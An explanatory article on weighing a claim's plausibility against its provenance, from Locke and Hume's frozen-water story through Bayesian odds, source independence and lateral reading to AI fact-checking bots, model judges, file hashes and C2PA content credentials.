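# Content plausibility and provenance as evidence in AI-assisted verification

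## Two ways to judge a claim: what it says and where it came from

Content plausibility and provenance are two kinds of evidence about whether a claim is true. Content plausibility is how likely a claim seems given what it says and background knowledge, regardless of who made it. Provenance is the history of a claim or file, including who made it, how they knew, and who passed it on. Courts and archives have used both for centuries, and AI systems now do some of the same work. People ask chatbots whether a post is true, research teams build programs that label claims as supported or refuted, and developers use one AI model to grade another's answers. Any of these systems can judge by content, provenance, or both, and the verdict alone often doesn't show which.

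### The king of Siam and the ice

In the late seventeenth century, the philosopher John Locke told a story in which the two kinds of evidence conflict. A Dutch ambassador told the king of Siam that in cold weather, water in Holland sometimes froze so hard that people walked on it, and that it would hold up an elephant. The king replied that he had believed the earlier strange stories because the ambassador seemed a sober and fair man, but "now I am sure you lie."

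The king was wrong, even though his judgement fit his experience. All the water he had ever seen, in every season, was liquid.

Locke used the story to separate two grounds for believing something that one cannot know for certain: its fit with one's own knowledge and experience, and the testimony of other people. How much a report rests on each ground can vary greatly with who hears it. An Englishman who hears that somebody walked across a frozen river in a hard winter believes it mostly because he remembers such winters. A listener born in the tropics has only the witnesses to rely on, so he has to consider how many there are, how honest they are, and whether they have a reason to lie.

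In the eighteenth century, David Hume's *Of Miracles* used a version of the story in which an Indian prince refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume thought the prince "reasoned justly". He argued that people trust witnesses only because they have found that reports usually match the facts. When a witness reports something very unusual, the listener's experience that witnesses are mostly right conflicts with their experience that such things do not happen, so a sensible listener trusts the report less than they would normally trust that witness.

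Hume added a note to the passage that is more useful than the verdict to anyone who checks claims. The people of Sumatra, he wrote, had always seen water fluid in their own climate, but they had never seen water in Muscovy in winter, so they could not reasonably be positive about what would happen to it there. They could not work it out by analogy either, because water turns hard all at once at the freezing point instead of thickening gradually as the air cools. Their lifetime of experience was therefore almost no evidence about water in Muscovy, though it was excellent evidence about water in hot countries.

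The prince wanted very strong testimony before he would believe in ice, which was reasonable. Locke's king went further and treated the strangeness of the claim as proof that the speaker was lying. Low plausibility is a good reason to ask for more evidence (Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much more), but it is not enough to reject a claim about conditions the listener has never observed.

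According to *The "Indian Prince" in Miracle Arguments of Hume and His Predecessors*, Hume's early critics objected that on his theory nobody could ever infer a novel fact, and that miracles are no more contrary to our uniform experience than ice was to the prince's. Even apart from miracles, the objection applies to any method that checks claims only by their fit with past experience. Such a method will reject true novel claims along with false ones, with no way to tell them apart.

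### What provenance covers

Archivists use the word provenance for information about the origins, custody and ownership of an item, as the Society of American Archivists defines it. C2PA (2025), a standards body for digital media, applies it to the facts about the history of an image, video, recording or document. For checking a claim, it helps to break provenance into three questions:

- Who first made the claim, and how did they know?
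- Did anyone alter the record between its origin and the copy at hand?
- Do other sources confirm it independently, or did they all get it from the same place?

Judging a claim by its origin mostly means judging the source's competence and honesty. The Dutch ambassador came from the country he was describing, so he was well placed to know about its winters. Over many claims, a checker can also assess source reliability, which is how often a source's reports on a given kind of question are correct. A newspaper may be very reliable on election results but poor on nutrition.

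A chain of custody is the documented sequence of holders and changes between an original record and the copy under examination, and it is used to check for alteration. Under the definition from NIST, the US standards agency, it records each person who handled the evidence, the date and time of each collection or transfer, and why each transfer was made. The concern behind such records is old. Locke noted that English courts accepted an attested copy of a record as good proof but refused a copy of a copy, however well attested. He extended the rule to testimony, which he said grows weaker with each further remove from the original.

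Independent corroboration means agreement between sources that did not get the claim from each other or from a shared origin. Twenty websites that reprint one agency story are one source, which is easy to overlook because repetition looks like confirmation. Locke also argued that a claim that began with a single witness is only as credible as that witness, even if hundreds of later writers cite it.

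These questions need separate answers because a record can pass one and fail another. Suppose a technician signs a form on 3 March stating that he inspected a boiler and found it safe, when he never entered the boiler room. The office locks the form in a cabinet that day and gives it to an investigator two years later, with a full log of everyone who handled it. The form is authentic, because the technician wrote it on that date and nobody has changed it since, but its statement that he inspected the boiler is false.

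The archival scholar Luciana Duranti drew this distinction in general terms in *Reliability and Authenticity* (1995). A record is authentic when it is the document it purports to be. It is reliable when a reader can treat it as the fact for which it is evidence. Proving that a record is authentic does not make it any more reliable than when it was made. In her account, reliability depends on how complete the record is and how tightly rules controlled its making. A reader needs to know that someone competent made the record soon after the events, as part of a regular routine, and with a duty to get it right or an interest in doing so. Duranti worried that people who kept electronic records were putting their effort into seals and time stamps, which cannot make an email reliable if its writer did not know the subject.

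The Society of American Archivists' entry on *authenticity* includes the same caution, as does C2PA's account of Content Credentials, its technology for attaching a signed history to a digital file. Software that validates a credential can confirm that the history is well formed, that nobody has tampered with it, and that the signer is on a list of trusted signers, but it does not check whether the history is true. In the boiler case, then, even an unbroken chain of custody would not show the investigator how the technician knew, which is the most important question.

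### Jones's two grounds of credibility

The philosopher Karen Jones has given Locke's division a more exact modern form, which Tilton (2022) sets out in *Rape Myths, Catastrophe, and Credibility*. Jones bases the credibility of testimony on how trustworthy the speaker is and how plausible the report is given the listener's background knowledge.

Trustworthiness has two components, competence and honesty. A speaker is competent about a claim if she tends to believe claims of that sort only when they are true. Honesty here means that she would tell the truth in exchanges like this one, so an obvious gain from lying counts against her even if she is truthful elsewhere. Plausibility is how well a report fits what the listener already believes. The worse the fit, the more astonishing and less credible the report is.

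Jones's main example is an asylum case. Fauziya Kassindja fled Togo in 1994 to escape a forced marriage and genital mutilation, and travelled through Germany to the United States. Judge Donald Ferlise rejected her application in August 1995, citing a lack of rationality, consistency and "inherent persuasiveness" in her testimony. Among other things, he found it surprising that she had managed in Germany with the help of two strangers. Yet a German woman who met Kassindja by chance in an airport had heard the same story, believed it, and given her somewhere to stay.

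Whether two strangers would help a young woman who is alone in a foreign airport is a question about how people behave, and the judge answered it from his own stock of experience, much as the king of Siam did. Plausibility is always plausibility to somebody. (Jones and Tilton disagree about how far a low opinion of the story may colour one's opinion of the speaker, or the reverse.)

Jones's trustworthiness is narrower than provenance. She has in mind a speaker in front of a listener, where there is no doubt about who is talking. Much of what people now want checked reaches them as a screenshot of a quotation or a video that strangers have reposted many times. The supposed speaker's competence and honesty matter only once somebody has established that this person said it, in those words. Checkers therefore have to consider alteration and independence as well as Jones's two grounds.

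### Three settings where AI does the checking

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write answers to questions. The model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, come to hold a great deal of information about the world. The information a model can produce without looking anything up is called its parametric knowledge. Retrieval is a search step that fetches outside documents, such as web pages, and adds them to the text the model works from.

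A model's parametric knowledge serves roughly the same purpose as the king's lifetime in Siam. It is broad, always available, and gives a quick sense of what is likely. It can also be outdated or wrong, as Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*. Retrieval is the closest a model comes to calling witnesses, though a retrieved page still raises the same three questions as any other source.

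Most people have probably encountered AI verification as an assistant that answers the question "is this true?". On the social network X, users can reply to a post and tag Grok, the platform's AI assistant, which typically posts an answer within seconds. According to Indicator, "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to the bot in its first six months on X. Renault, Mosleh and Rand, in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests to Grok and a rival assistant, Perplexity, between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied 169,137 posts that called on Grok and found that users mainly wanted to obtain or verify information. About three quarters of those users called on Grok only once.

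Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 such requests from January and February 2026. In about 90% of the answered requests, the dispute was over whether the content of the post was factual. Only 4.6% concerned whether a quotation came from the person named, and 5% whether an image or video was authentic. Only 30.4% of the answers named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches and 9.8% gave just a verdict. These shares are approximate because a language model did the sorting. Grok may well have searched the web before writing many of the answers without links, but a reader who sees only "reports confirm this" cannot tell who reported it or how they knew.

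Wack and Warren also found that Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 posts and judged 51.4% of them to be true. On a sample of these verdicts, Perplexity agreed with 84.2% of the "true" ones and 79.8% of the "false" ones. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the two models probably learned from much of the same text and so are not fully independent. If the 51.4% figure is roughly right, people who doubt a post are about as likely to be doubting an accurate one as an inaccurate one, so about half of the posts they ask about are at risk of false rejection, where a checker labels a true claim false or unsupported.

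Researchers have also built systems that check a written claim against retrieved documents and label it. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) divides the work into three stages. The model splits a complicated claim into smaller ones that it can check, then finds and summarises outside evidence, then writes a justification and gives a verdict. The usual labels are SUPPORT, REFUTE and NOT ENOUGH INFO. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes the longer sequence used in CheckThat!, a series of shared tasks for research teams. There, a system first picks out claims worth checking and looks for an existing fact-check. After the verdict, it writes a short explanation or, since 2026, a full article. The organisers want such systems because human fact-checkers cannot keep up on their own.

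A system of this kind can cite documents without working from provenance. One of Deng and colleagues' examples is the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. A model can label that SUPPORT because a retrieved sentence supports it, or because it learned the fact in training and would have given the same label without any documents. The label is correct either way, so we can't tell from a high accuracy score which happened.

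In the remaining setting, the judge usually assesses a whole answer or piece of work. A model judge is a language model that grades the work of people or of other models. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) describes giving a powerful model written judging instructions and the output to grade. Human experts are still the gold standard there, but they are slow and expensive. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, likewise attributes the spread of model judges to the cost of human evaluation.

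*Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a test of 21 judges over 541,000 judgments. Judges that gave the same verdict when asked twice often had a strong position bias, meaning that where an answer appeared affected its grade. A consistent verdict is therefore weak evidence that a judge has responded to the merits of the answer. A judge always has the answer's content but often has no information about how the author arrived at it, so a fluent answer with an invented source may look just like one with a real source.

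### When plausibility may stand in for provenance

Judging a claim's plausibility takes little effort and is always possible. A person forms an impression of the claim while reading it, and a language model can produce a verdict from parametric knowledge without searching. Tracing provenance takes more work because someone has to find the first speaker, compare copies, and work out which of the agreeing sources copied from which. The trail is often missing. C2PA acknowledges that even its signed histories are not always complete, since someone can modify a file without updating the record.

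Tracing every claim to its origin is neither possible nor worthwhile. Sperber et al. (2010) argue that, for human listeners, the value of checking a speaker's competence depends on how much effort the check takes and how reliable it is. The same trade-off faces anyone who sets up an AI system to verify claims, or who has to decide whether to believe such a system. They must decide when a judgement of plausibility can substitute for provenance, and when the checker has to find out where the claim came from.

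## How much weight each kind of evidence should get

Whether plausibility can substitute for provenance depends on how likely the claim seems to begin with and how good the available sources are. Bayes' rule combines the two. Content plausibility supplies the prior, the probability a checker gives a claim before counting the evidence in hand. Provenance supplies most of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

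### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 2% means odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The rule is then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds are the odds after accounting for the evidence. Odds of a to b equal a probability of a / (a + b).

Suppose a checker hears a rumour that a company's chief executive has resigned, and knows that about one in fifty such rumours is true. The prior is then about 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. A trade journalist then reports the resignation. If she reports 95% of the true rumours that reach her and 1% of the false ones, her report has a likelihood ratio of 95. It raises the odds to 95 to 49, a probability of about 66%. An anonymous account that repeats 60% of true rumours and 30% of false ones has a likelihood ratio of 2. Its post alone would raise the odds only to 2 to 49, a probability of about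 4%.

Even though the journalist is careful, her report makes the claim only 66% likely to be true, because false rumours are much more common than true ones. Out of 5,000 rumours, 100 are true and 4,900 are false. She reports 95 of the true ones and 49 of the false ones, so 95 of her 144 reports are true.

This also shows why a source's likelihood ratio differs from its reliability. The journalist is right in 66% of her resignation reports, but if half of all the rumours were true, the same habits would make her right 99% of the time. A good record on likely claims is therefore little help in predicting how accurate she will be on unlikely ones.

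Millican (2013), in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, gives a more extreme case. One person in a million has a condition, and a test for it is right 99.9% of the time, whether or not the person has the condition. Somebody who tests positive has a 1 in 1,002 chance of having it. Most people guess far higher because they overlook the base rate, which is how often something is true across a defined class of cases.

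Evidence makes a claim more likely than not only if its likelihood ratio is greater than the odds against the claim. For the resignation, the ratio has to be above 49. If the king of Siam put the odds against solid water at 1,000 to 1, he needed testimony with a ratio above 1,000. If he put the probability at zero, no testimony could have changed his mind, because multiplying zero odds by any ratio still gives zero.

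The calculation partly shows when tracing a source is worthwhile. If the resignation had a prior of 98%, the anonymous post would raise it to 99% and the journalist's report to 99.98%, so finding out which of them was behind the story would hardly matter unless a mistake would have very serious consequences. If the prior were 2%, the post would raise it to 4% and the report to 66%, so identifying the source would matter much more.

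Tracing a claim's source may still be useful when the claim seems too unlikely for any available source to make it credible, because the prior may be wrong, as the king's was.

In practice nobody knows these numbers exactly. A checker can still try several values and see whether the verdict changes.

### What a second-hand report is worth

Often the evidence is inconclusive and the checker has only somebody's word to go on. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) derives the value of such a report for an experiment on how much language models trust different people.

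There are two urns. In the red urn, a share p of the chips are red and the rest are blue. In the blue urn, a share p are blue and the rest are red. Somebody chooses an urn without saying which. A reporter draws a chip from it and announces its colour correctly with probability q.

The reporter can announce "red" after seeing a red chip and reporting it correctly, or after seeing a blue chip and getting it wrong. Adding the two routes gives:

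- If it is the red urn: pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − p) + q(2p − 1)
- If it is the blue urn: (1 − p)q + p(1 − q) = p − q(2p − 1)

The likelihood ratio of a "red" report is the first line divided by the second:

((1 − p) + q(2p − 1)) / (p − q(2p − 1))

With p = 0.7 and q = 0.8, the ratio is 0.62/0.38, or about 1.6. For a checker who saw the red chip directly, it would be 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. A checker who starts from even odds would reach 62% after the report, compared with 70% after seeing the chip.

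When q is 0.5, both lines equal 0.5 and the ratio is 1, so the report has no effect. A checker who gives a source 0.5 because they feel unable to assess it is therefore ignoring the report, even if they only meant to be cautious. A q of 0.6 discounts the report but still gives it some weight, with a ratio of about 1.2. A reporter who is always wrong (q = 0) is as useful as one who is always right, provided the checker knows this and reverses every report.

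The formula also limits how much weight a report can carry. Even if the urns were completely different, so that one chip settled the question, the ratio would be only q/(1 − q), which is 4 for a reporter who is right 80% of the time. The same limit applies to this reporter's account of a DNA test result, even if the test itself is almost conclusive.

Longer chains weaken the evidence further. Suppose a second person passes on what the first one announced, and is also right 80% of the time. The second person reports the correct colour if both are right or both are wrong, which happens 68% of the time, and the ratio drops from 1.6 to 1.3. A third person brings it down to 1.2, which is consistent with Locke's suspicion of copies of copies.

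Earman's *Hume's Abject Failure* describes how John Craig, in 1699, estimated how fast testimony weakens as people hand it on, then used the estimate to calculate a date for the Second Coming. Craig assumed that Christ would return before the evidence for the Gospels ran out. Hume answered that the links in this chain were all printers and copyists, who do much the same faithful work each time. The arithmetic supports him. If each of a hundred copyists wrongly reverses a yes-or-no statement one time in a thousand, the final copy is still right about 91% of the time. A record copied by many careful people can therefore be better evidence than a rumour passed on by two careless people.

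### Price's lottery

Richard Price, a minister, prepared Bayes's essay for publication after Bayes's death. Stigler (2018), in *Richard Price, the First Bayesian*, argues that he did so to refute Hume on miracles. Hume held that testimony can establish a miracle only if the falsehood of the testimony would be more improbable than the miracle. In 1767 Price replied that people routinely and sensibly believe reports that fail this test.

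One of his examples is a newspaper that is right two times in three. Newspapers mostly print uncommon things, such as a woman giving birth to triplets or a man turning 100. Suppose the paper prints nine such stories, each more improbable than the paper making a mistake. A reader who followed Hume's maxim would reject all nine, although by assumption six are true.

Price's lottery example, given here with modern figures, makes the same point more sharply. A newspaper prints the winning number in a lottery with ten million tickets, and it is right 99% of the time. The chance of a mistake is one in a hundred, while the chance that this number won was one in ten million. On Hume's maxim, the reader should reject the report whatever number the newspaper prints.

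The maxim goes wrong because it includes every possible mistake, when only a mistake that puts this number in the paper matters. If the number lost, the newspaper must have made an error and printed this number out of 9,999,999 wrong ones. The chance of that is about one in a billion. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 divided by one billionth, or about 990 million. That is enough to overcome the prior and give posterior odds of 99 to 1, so the reader should be 99% confident that the number won.

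This works only if errors fall evenly across the wrong numbers. They don't when a ticket holder announces that her own number has won. Suppose every winner would announce it, and one loser in a thousand would lie about it. Her announcement has a likelihood ratio of 1,000, but the chance that she won is still only about 1 in 10,000. Price wrote that if people had bet on a number, they would doubt a man who knew of the bet and reported that the number had come up, but would believe a stranger who knew nothing of it.

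Price then went too far. He held that an honest witness's report gives the same probability to any event the senses can judge, however unlikely the event was beforehand. In one of his cases, a witness who is wrong one time in ten reports that somebody drew a black ball in the dark from a heap of 99 white balls and one black one. Price put the odds that the report was true at 9 to 1.

Earman shows that in cases like the following, it is a mistake to judge a report by the witness's reliability alone. Suppose an urn holds 99 white balls and one black ball, and a witness who is right 90% of the time reports that a ball drawn at random is black. There are only two colours, so every error about a white ball produces a report of a black one. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.9/0.1, or 9, and the prior odds of black are 1 to 99. Multiplying them gives odds of 1 to 11, so the report has only a 1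 in 12 chance of being true.

The content of a claim affects both its prior probability and how easily a mistake or a lie would have produced that exact claim. Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, corrects Hume's maxim along these lines, so that testimony makes an improbable event credible only if a false report of that very event would be less probable than the event itself.

A detailed report from somebody with nothing to gain often deserves much more belief than the low prior probability of its claims suggests. When a yes-or-no label reports something rare, it is more likely to be wrong than the labeller's accuracy suggests. Details are weaker evidence when the source may have invented them to be convincing, and probably also when they come from a language model, since a program trained to produce likely text will tend to make plausible mistakes.

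### Counting the same doubt twice

An implausible claim is also a reason to trust its source less. This inference is legitimate, but the calculation is easy to get wrong, as a model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann shows. In their model, a source is either reliable and always reports the truth, or unreliable and answers at random.

Take a claim with a prior of 10% and a source that has an 80% chance of being reliable. If the source is unreliable, it asserts the claim half the time, whether or not the claim is true. In 1,000 cases like this, the source would assert the claim 180 times:

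| | Claim is true | Claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable source asserts it | 80 | 0 |
| Unreliable source asserts it | 10 | 90 |

The claim is true in 90 of the 180 cases, so the report should raise its probability from 10% to 50%. The same report should lower trust in the source from 80% to 44%, because the source is reliable in 80 of the 180 cases.

Using the 44% to judge the claim again is a mistake, because it counts the claim's implausibility twice. Trust in the source fell to 44% only because the claim was implausible. Suppose a checker reruns the calculation with 44% trust and the original prior of 10%. The claim's probability comes out at 22%, although no new evidence has arrived. A third pass gives 13%, and further passes bring the probability back towards 10%, as if nobody had reported anything.

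People count the same evidence twice when they dismiss a story because of its source and distrust the source because of that story. Software could do it too, if one step scored a source partly on how plausible its claim was and a later step combined that score with the claim's plausibility.

The checker can use the 44% to judge the source's next claim on an unrelated matter, but should be ready to revise it. If the surprising claim turns out to be true, the 90 false cases drop out of the table and trust in the source should rise to 80 out of 90, or 89%, which is higher than it was at the start.

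### Judging sources by whether they say what one expects

The safest way to measure a source's reliability is to compare its past reports with what happened. A manufacturer can do this for a pregnancy test because it eventually becomes clear who was pregnant. Many sources have no such record, so a checker may instead judge them by how well their reports fit what the checker already believes. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) gives the example of someone who tells you that the Earth is flat. You may become very slightly more inclined to believe it, but you will also trust the speaker less.

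There is a good case for judging a source partly by how plausible its reports are. A surprising report is evidence about its source, as the Bovens and Hartmann model shows, and sometimes it is the only evidence available. Henderson and Gebharter, in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, write that it is clearly not wrong for prior opinions to play some role when people update their beliefs. It is harder to say when that role becomes bias.

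Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) used simulations in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* to test whether the method leads to accurate beliefs. A simulated agent received ten reports on a yes-or-no question from one source. After each report, it revised both its belief and its trust in the source, using a model by the philosopher Erik Olsson in which a source can be anything from always right to always wrong. The researchers compared this agent with one whose trust stayed fixed at 0.66, and ran each combination of settings 1,000 times.

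When the agents had no useful prior knowledge, revising trust made little difference, and it made beliefs somewhat less accurate when the source was right well over half the time. Neither agent could form accurate beliefs when the source was usually wrong. An agent that starts with mild trust tends to believe the early reports, and later false reports seem to confirm them, so its trust grows.

Knowing the true base rate of the claim helped the agent that revised its trust do somewhat better overall and judge the source more accurately, although errors remained large over much of the range. When claims were very rare or very common, the agent relied so heavily on the base rate that it almost ignored the source's report.

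The method also makes trust in a source depend on what the reader already believes. In the Bovens and Hartmann example, a reader who thinks a claim 10% likely lowers their trust in the source from 80% to 44% when it reports the claim. Another reader who starts with the same trust but thinks the claim 90% likely raises their trust to 88%. After several reports like this, the two readers may no longer accept the same sources.

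Von Sydow and colleagues found something similar in simulated networks of 50 agents that exchanged opinions about a true claim. Agents that revised their trust approached the truth faster at first, but when the evidence was right only 66% of the time, agents with fixed trust later overtook them. Although the agents were given no motive to disagree, those that revised their trust split into lasting opposed camps in some runs, because each side came to treat the other's reports as evidence for its own view.

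These are simple worlds with one question and a made-up starting level of trust, so the exact figures shouldn't be applied to real sources. But the results are a reason to prefer a record of verified outcomes when one exists, and to judge sources by how well their claims match the checker's expectations only on subjects where the checker's base rates are good. Rating websites by their agreement with a language model's parametric knowledge would be risky for the same reason, because it could lower a site's rating for correctly reporting something that happened after the model's training.

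### Why ten copies count once

Several weak sources can add up to strong evidence if they are independent, because under Bayes' rule the checker multiplies the likelihood ratios of their reports. According to *The True Title of Bayes's Essay* (2013), Price's basic point against Hume was that Hume underestimated the effect of multiple independent witnesses.

The resignation rumour started with a prior of 2%, and one anonymous account with a likelihood ratio of 2 raised its probability to 4%. If ten such accounts post the rumour independently, the combined ratio is 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024. The odds become 1,024 to 49, a probability of about 95%. Earman points out that the witnesses need not be right most of the time, as long as each is more likely to assert the claim when it is true than when it is false.

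Now suppose that nine of the accounts simply repost whatever the first one posts. Once the first has posted the rumour, the other nine will post it whether or not the executive has resigned. Each copy therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1. The combined ratio is 2 × 1 × 1 and so on, which is still 2, and the probability stays at 4%. The checker has ten posts and one report. (Repetition can sway language models as well as people.)

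Some copies deserve a little weight. If a news site reprints every true agency story but catches and drops a fifth of the false ones, its decision to reprint a story has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.8, or 1.25. A second journalist's separate report would deserve much more weight.

Usually a checker doesn't know whether the sources copied each other. Millican (2013) argues that witnesses must be independent and that the person relying on them must also know this. Suppose the checker looked at just these ten accounts, found the rumour on all of them, and had beforehand put the chance that nine were copying the tenth at only 1%. The probability of the resignation is then about 8%, rather than 95%.

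Ten independent accounts would rarely all post the same rumour. If each posts 60% of true rumours, all ten would post a given true one about six times in a thousand, whereas ten linked accounts would all post it 60% of the time. Complete agreement is therefore a sign of copying and should turn a small suspicion into a strong one.

To get back to a probability near 95%, the checker would have to find out where each account got the story. If the ten posts trace back to two accounts that did not copy each other or a shared source, they count as two reports, so the combined likelihood ratio is 4 and the probability that the executive has resigned is about 8%.

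## Tracing where a claim or a file came from

To learn whether ten accounts posted the resignation rumour independently, somebody has to look up each account and work out where it got the story. Almost any claim can go through the same five steps:

1. Leave the page and look up who is behind it.
2. Find the earliest appearance of the claim or file.
3. Ask how the first person to make the claim could have known.
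4. Count the independent origins.
5. Check whether anybody has altered the record.

The cheapest step comes first. It often takes less than a minute, and sometimes it makes the others unnecessary.

### Leaving the page

In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge live websites while thinking aloud. One task used two articles about bullying. The first came from the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The second came from the American College of Pediatricians, a group of perhaps 200 to 500 members that broke away from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The College's article looked scientific, with an abstract, a list of references and a doctor's name.

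Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable, while 60% of the students chose the College and half the historians hedged. Seven historians commented on the College's references, mostly as a reason to trust the article. One fact-checker spent eight seconds on the College's page before searching for the organisation's name elsewhere. When he returned more than a minute later, he noticed the advice that schools should not single out any group and recognised it as a way of opposing help for gay pupils. He said he would never have known that from the article alone.

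Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading, because the reader opens new tabs across the browser instead of reading down the page. It also worked in their second task, on a minimumwage.com article arguing that Danish-style wages would raise food prices and eliminate jobs. The site lists its parent as the Employment Policies Institute, a "non-profit research organization". Neither minimumwage.com nor the institute's website mentions that the institute was created by a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels. All ten fact-checkers discovered the firm, compared with six historians and 40% of the students.

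The third task was to find out who paid the legal costs of nine schoolchildren who sued California over teacher tenure. The students were quickest, but many took the funder's name from a partisan site and stopped searching.

| Average result | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the College's site (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Judging the Academy's site (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
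| Judging minimumwage.com, before any hint (0 to 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Time to find the site's parent | 51 s | 3 min 40 s | 5 min 18 s |
| Finding and confirming who paid for the lawsuit (0 to 4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Time to find who paid | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |

Two of the groups had only ten people each, so the exact gaps could easily change in a larger study. Two of the historians also worked much as the fact-checkers did. The researchers picked sites that looked more neutral than they were, and reading down the page helps least on such sites.

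The scores for the first two tasks measure whether people found out who was behind a site, not whether they judged its claims correctly. A restaurant lobby can be right that Danish wages raise food prices, but discovering that the lobby is behind the site is a reason to look for the figures elsewhere.

### From the first appearance to the first witness

The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, the UN human rights office's guide for investigators who work with online material, recommends saying "first copy found online" rather than "first copy online". Somebody may have deleted the original, or shared it in a private messaging group before anyone posted it publicly. The oldest copy a checker finds therefore shows only that the file existed by that date. This is still enough to expose an old picture passed off as a new one, a common kind of fake, because a picture that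 was online in 2019 cannot show an event in 2025.

Once the checker has found who first made a claim, the protocol suggests ways to judge what that person could have known. If an account posts about events in a particular country, its other posts may show whether the owner is there. Who funds the person also matters, as does whether they wrote at the time or long afterwards. Precise claims are easier to prove or disprove than vague ones.

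Counting a claim's origins is difficult, even for professionals. One of Wineburg and McGrew's fact-checkers read on SourceWatch, a reference site, that a *New York Times* reporter had visited the Employment Policies Institute and seen no sign that it had an office. She followed the citation to a National Public Radio story and searched it for the institute's name. This was a good check on whether SourceWatch had a real source, but the claim about the office still had only one origin, the reporter's visit. In the lawsuit task, people earned full marks for naming the funder from one well-established source and confirming it in another. They did not have to check whether the second source had copied the first.

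### Finding the place and time of a picture

In a reverse image search, the query is a picture instead of words. The search engine turns the picture into numbers that describe its shapes and colours, compares them with the numbers for pictures it has indexed, and returns the closest matches. The checker opens the matches, looks for the oldest, and reads the caption it had then. For a video, the checker searches with several still frames.

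An older copy of a picture can prove a caption wrong, but failing to find one proves much less, because search engines do not index private messages or deleted posts, and cropping or mirroring a picture can hide a match. The results also include pictures that merely look alike, so the checker has to compare details such as the folds in a sleeve before deciding that two pictures are the same. An article's date can also mislead, because the website may have added the photograph later.

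Geolocation means working out where somebody took a picture by matching a skyline, a road layout or a building to maps and satellite images. Shadows can then help establish the time of day. The height of an object divided by the length of its shadow on level ground is the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon, so a two-metre post with a two-metre shadow puts the sun at 45 degrees. At a known place on a known date, the sun usually reaches that angle once in the morning and once in the afternoon, and the shadow's direction shows which. An investigator cannot work out the year from the shadow, because the sun follows almost the same path every year.

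A good match shows where the camera was, but not who the people are or what happened before the recording began. The method may fail completely on a close-up or an indoor scene. It can also mislead a checker who forgets that an image generator may reproduce a real street.

The file may also contain metadata, such as when and where a picture was taken and the camera model. Social media platforms often remove or replace this when they convert an upload, and anyone can edit it with free software. Missing metadata is therefore normal in a picture from social media and is very weak evidence that the person who posted it is dishonest.

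### File hashes and custody logs

A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from all the data in a file. Changing a single pixel in an image gives a completely different string. An investigator calculates and records the hash when collecting a file, then calculates it again later. If the two strings match, the file has almost certainly not changed since the investigator collected it.

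A matching hash doesn't show what happened to the file before the hash was recorded. A mismatch can also mislead, because a platform that compresses a photograph changes its hash even if the picture looks identical. The comparison is worthless if one person can replace both the file and the recorded hash, so it helps to store them separately.

The hash is one entry in a custody log. For evidence that may go to court, OHCHR's minimum is to collect the web address, the page's source code, and an image of the full page with the date and time. It is also good practice to collect the media files and their metadata, relevant comments, details of the uploader, the collector's name, and the hash. The investigator then stores an untouched copy, works on a duplicate, and writes down every change. According to The Engine Room's *Resources for Human Rights Documenters*, the International Criminal Court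 also wants the identity of the source and the original author.

A custody log can have gaps. It also usually starts when an investigator downloads the file, perhaps years after somebody made it and after hundreds of strangers have reposted it, so a file with a complete log can still be fake.

### Signed content credentials

The Content Credentials standard from C2PA tries to start the record earlier, when a camera or program creates the file. It works roughly like this:

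1. The camera or program writes a set of statements about the file, including what somebody did to it ("created" or "edited", for example) and a hash that ties the statements to this exact file.
2. It signs them with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should have. A certificate from a recognised authority links the key to the signer.
3. A trusted time-stamping service can confirm that the signed file existed at a certain moment.
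4. Later, a viewer's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature, and looks for the certificate's issuer on a trust list. It should also check whether the issuer has since cancelled the certificate.

A file that passes a signature check has not changed since it was signed, but its recorded history may still be false. C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification bases trust in a credential's contents on the signer's identity, so a credential's reliability depends largely on whether the signer is trustworthy and has kept the signing key secure.

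The simplest way to defeat a credential is to strip the signed data out of the file. Quinn (2025), presenting for the press standards body IPTC, called it an "obvious shortcoming" that anyone can do this. C2PA acknowledges that social media platforms routinely do it by accident when they resize pictures.

A stolen key is more dangerous, because the thief can sign anything in the owner's name and the signature will pass every mathematical check. The issuer can respond by revoking the certificate. Trusted time-stamps can then help separate signatures made before the theft from later ones, if someone knows when the theft happened.

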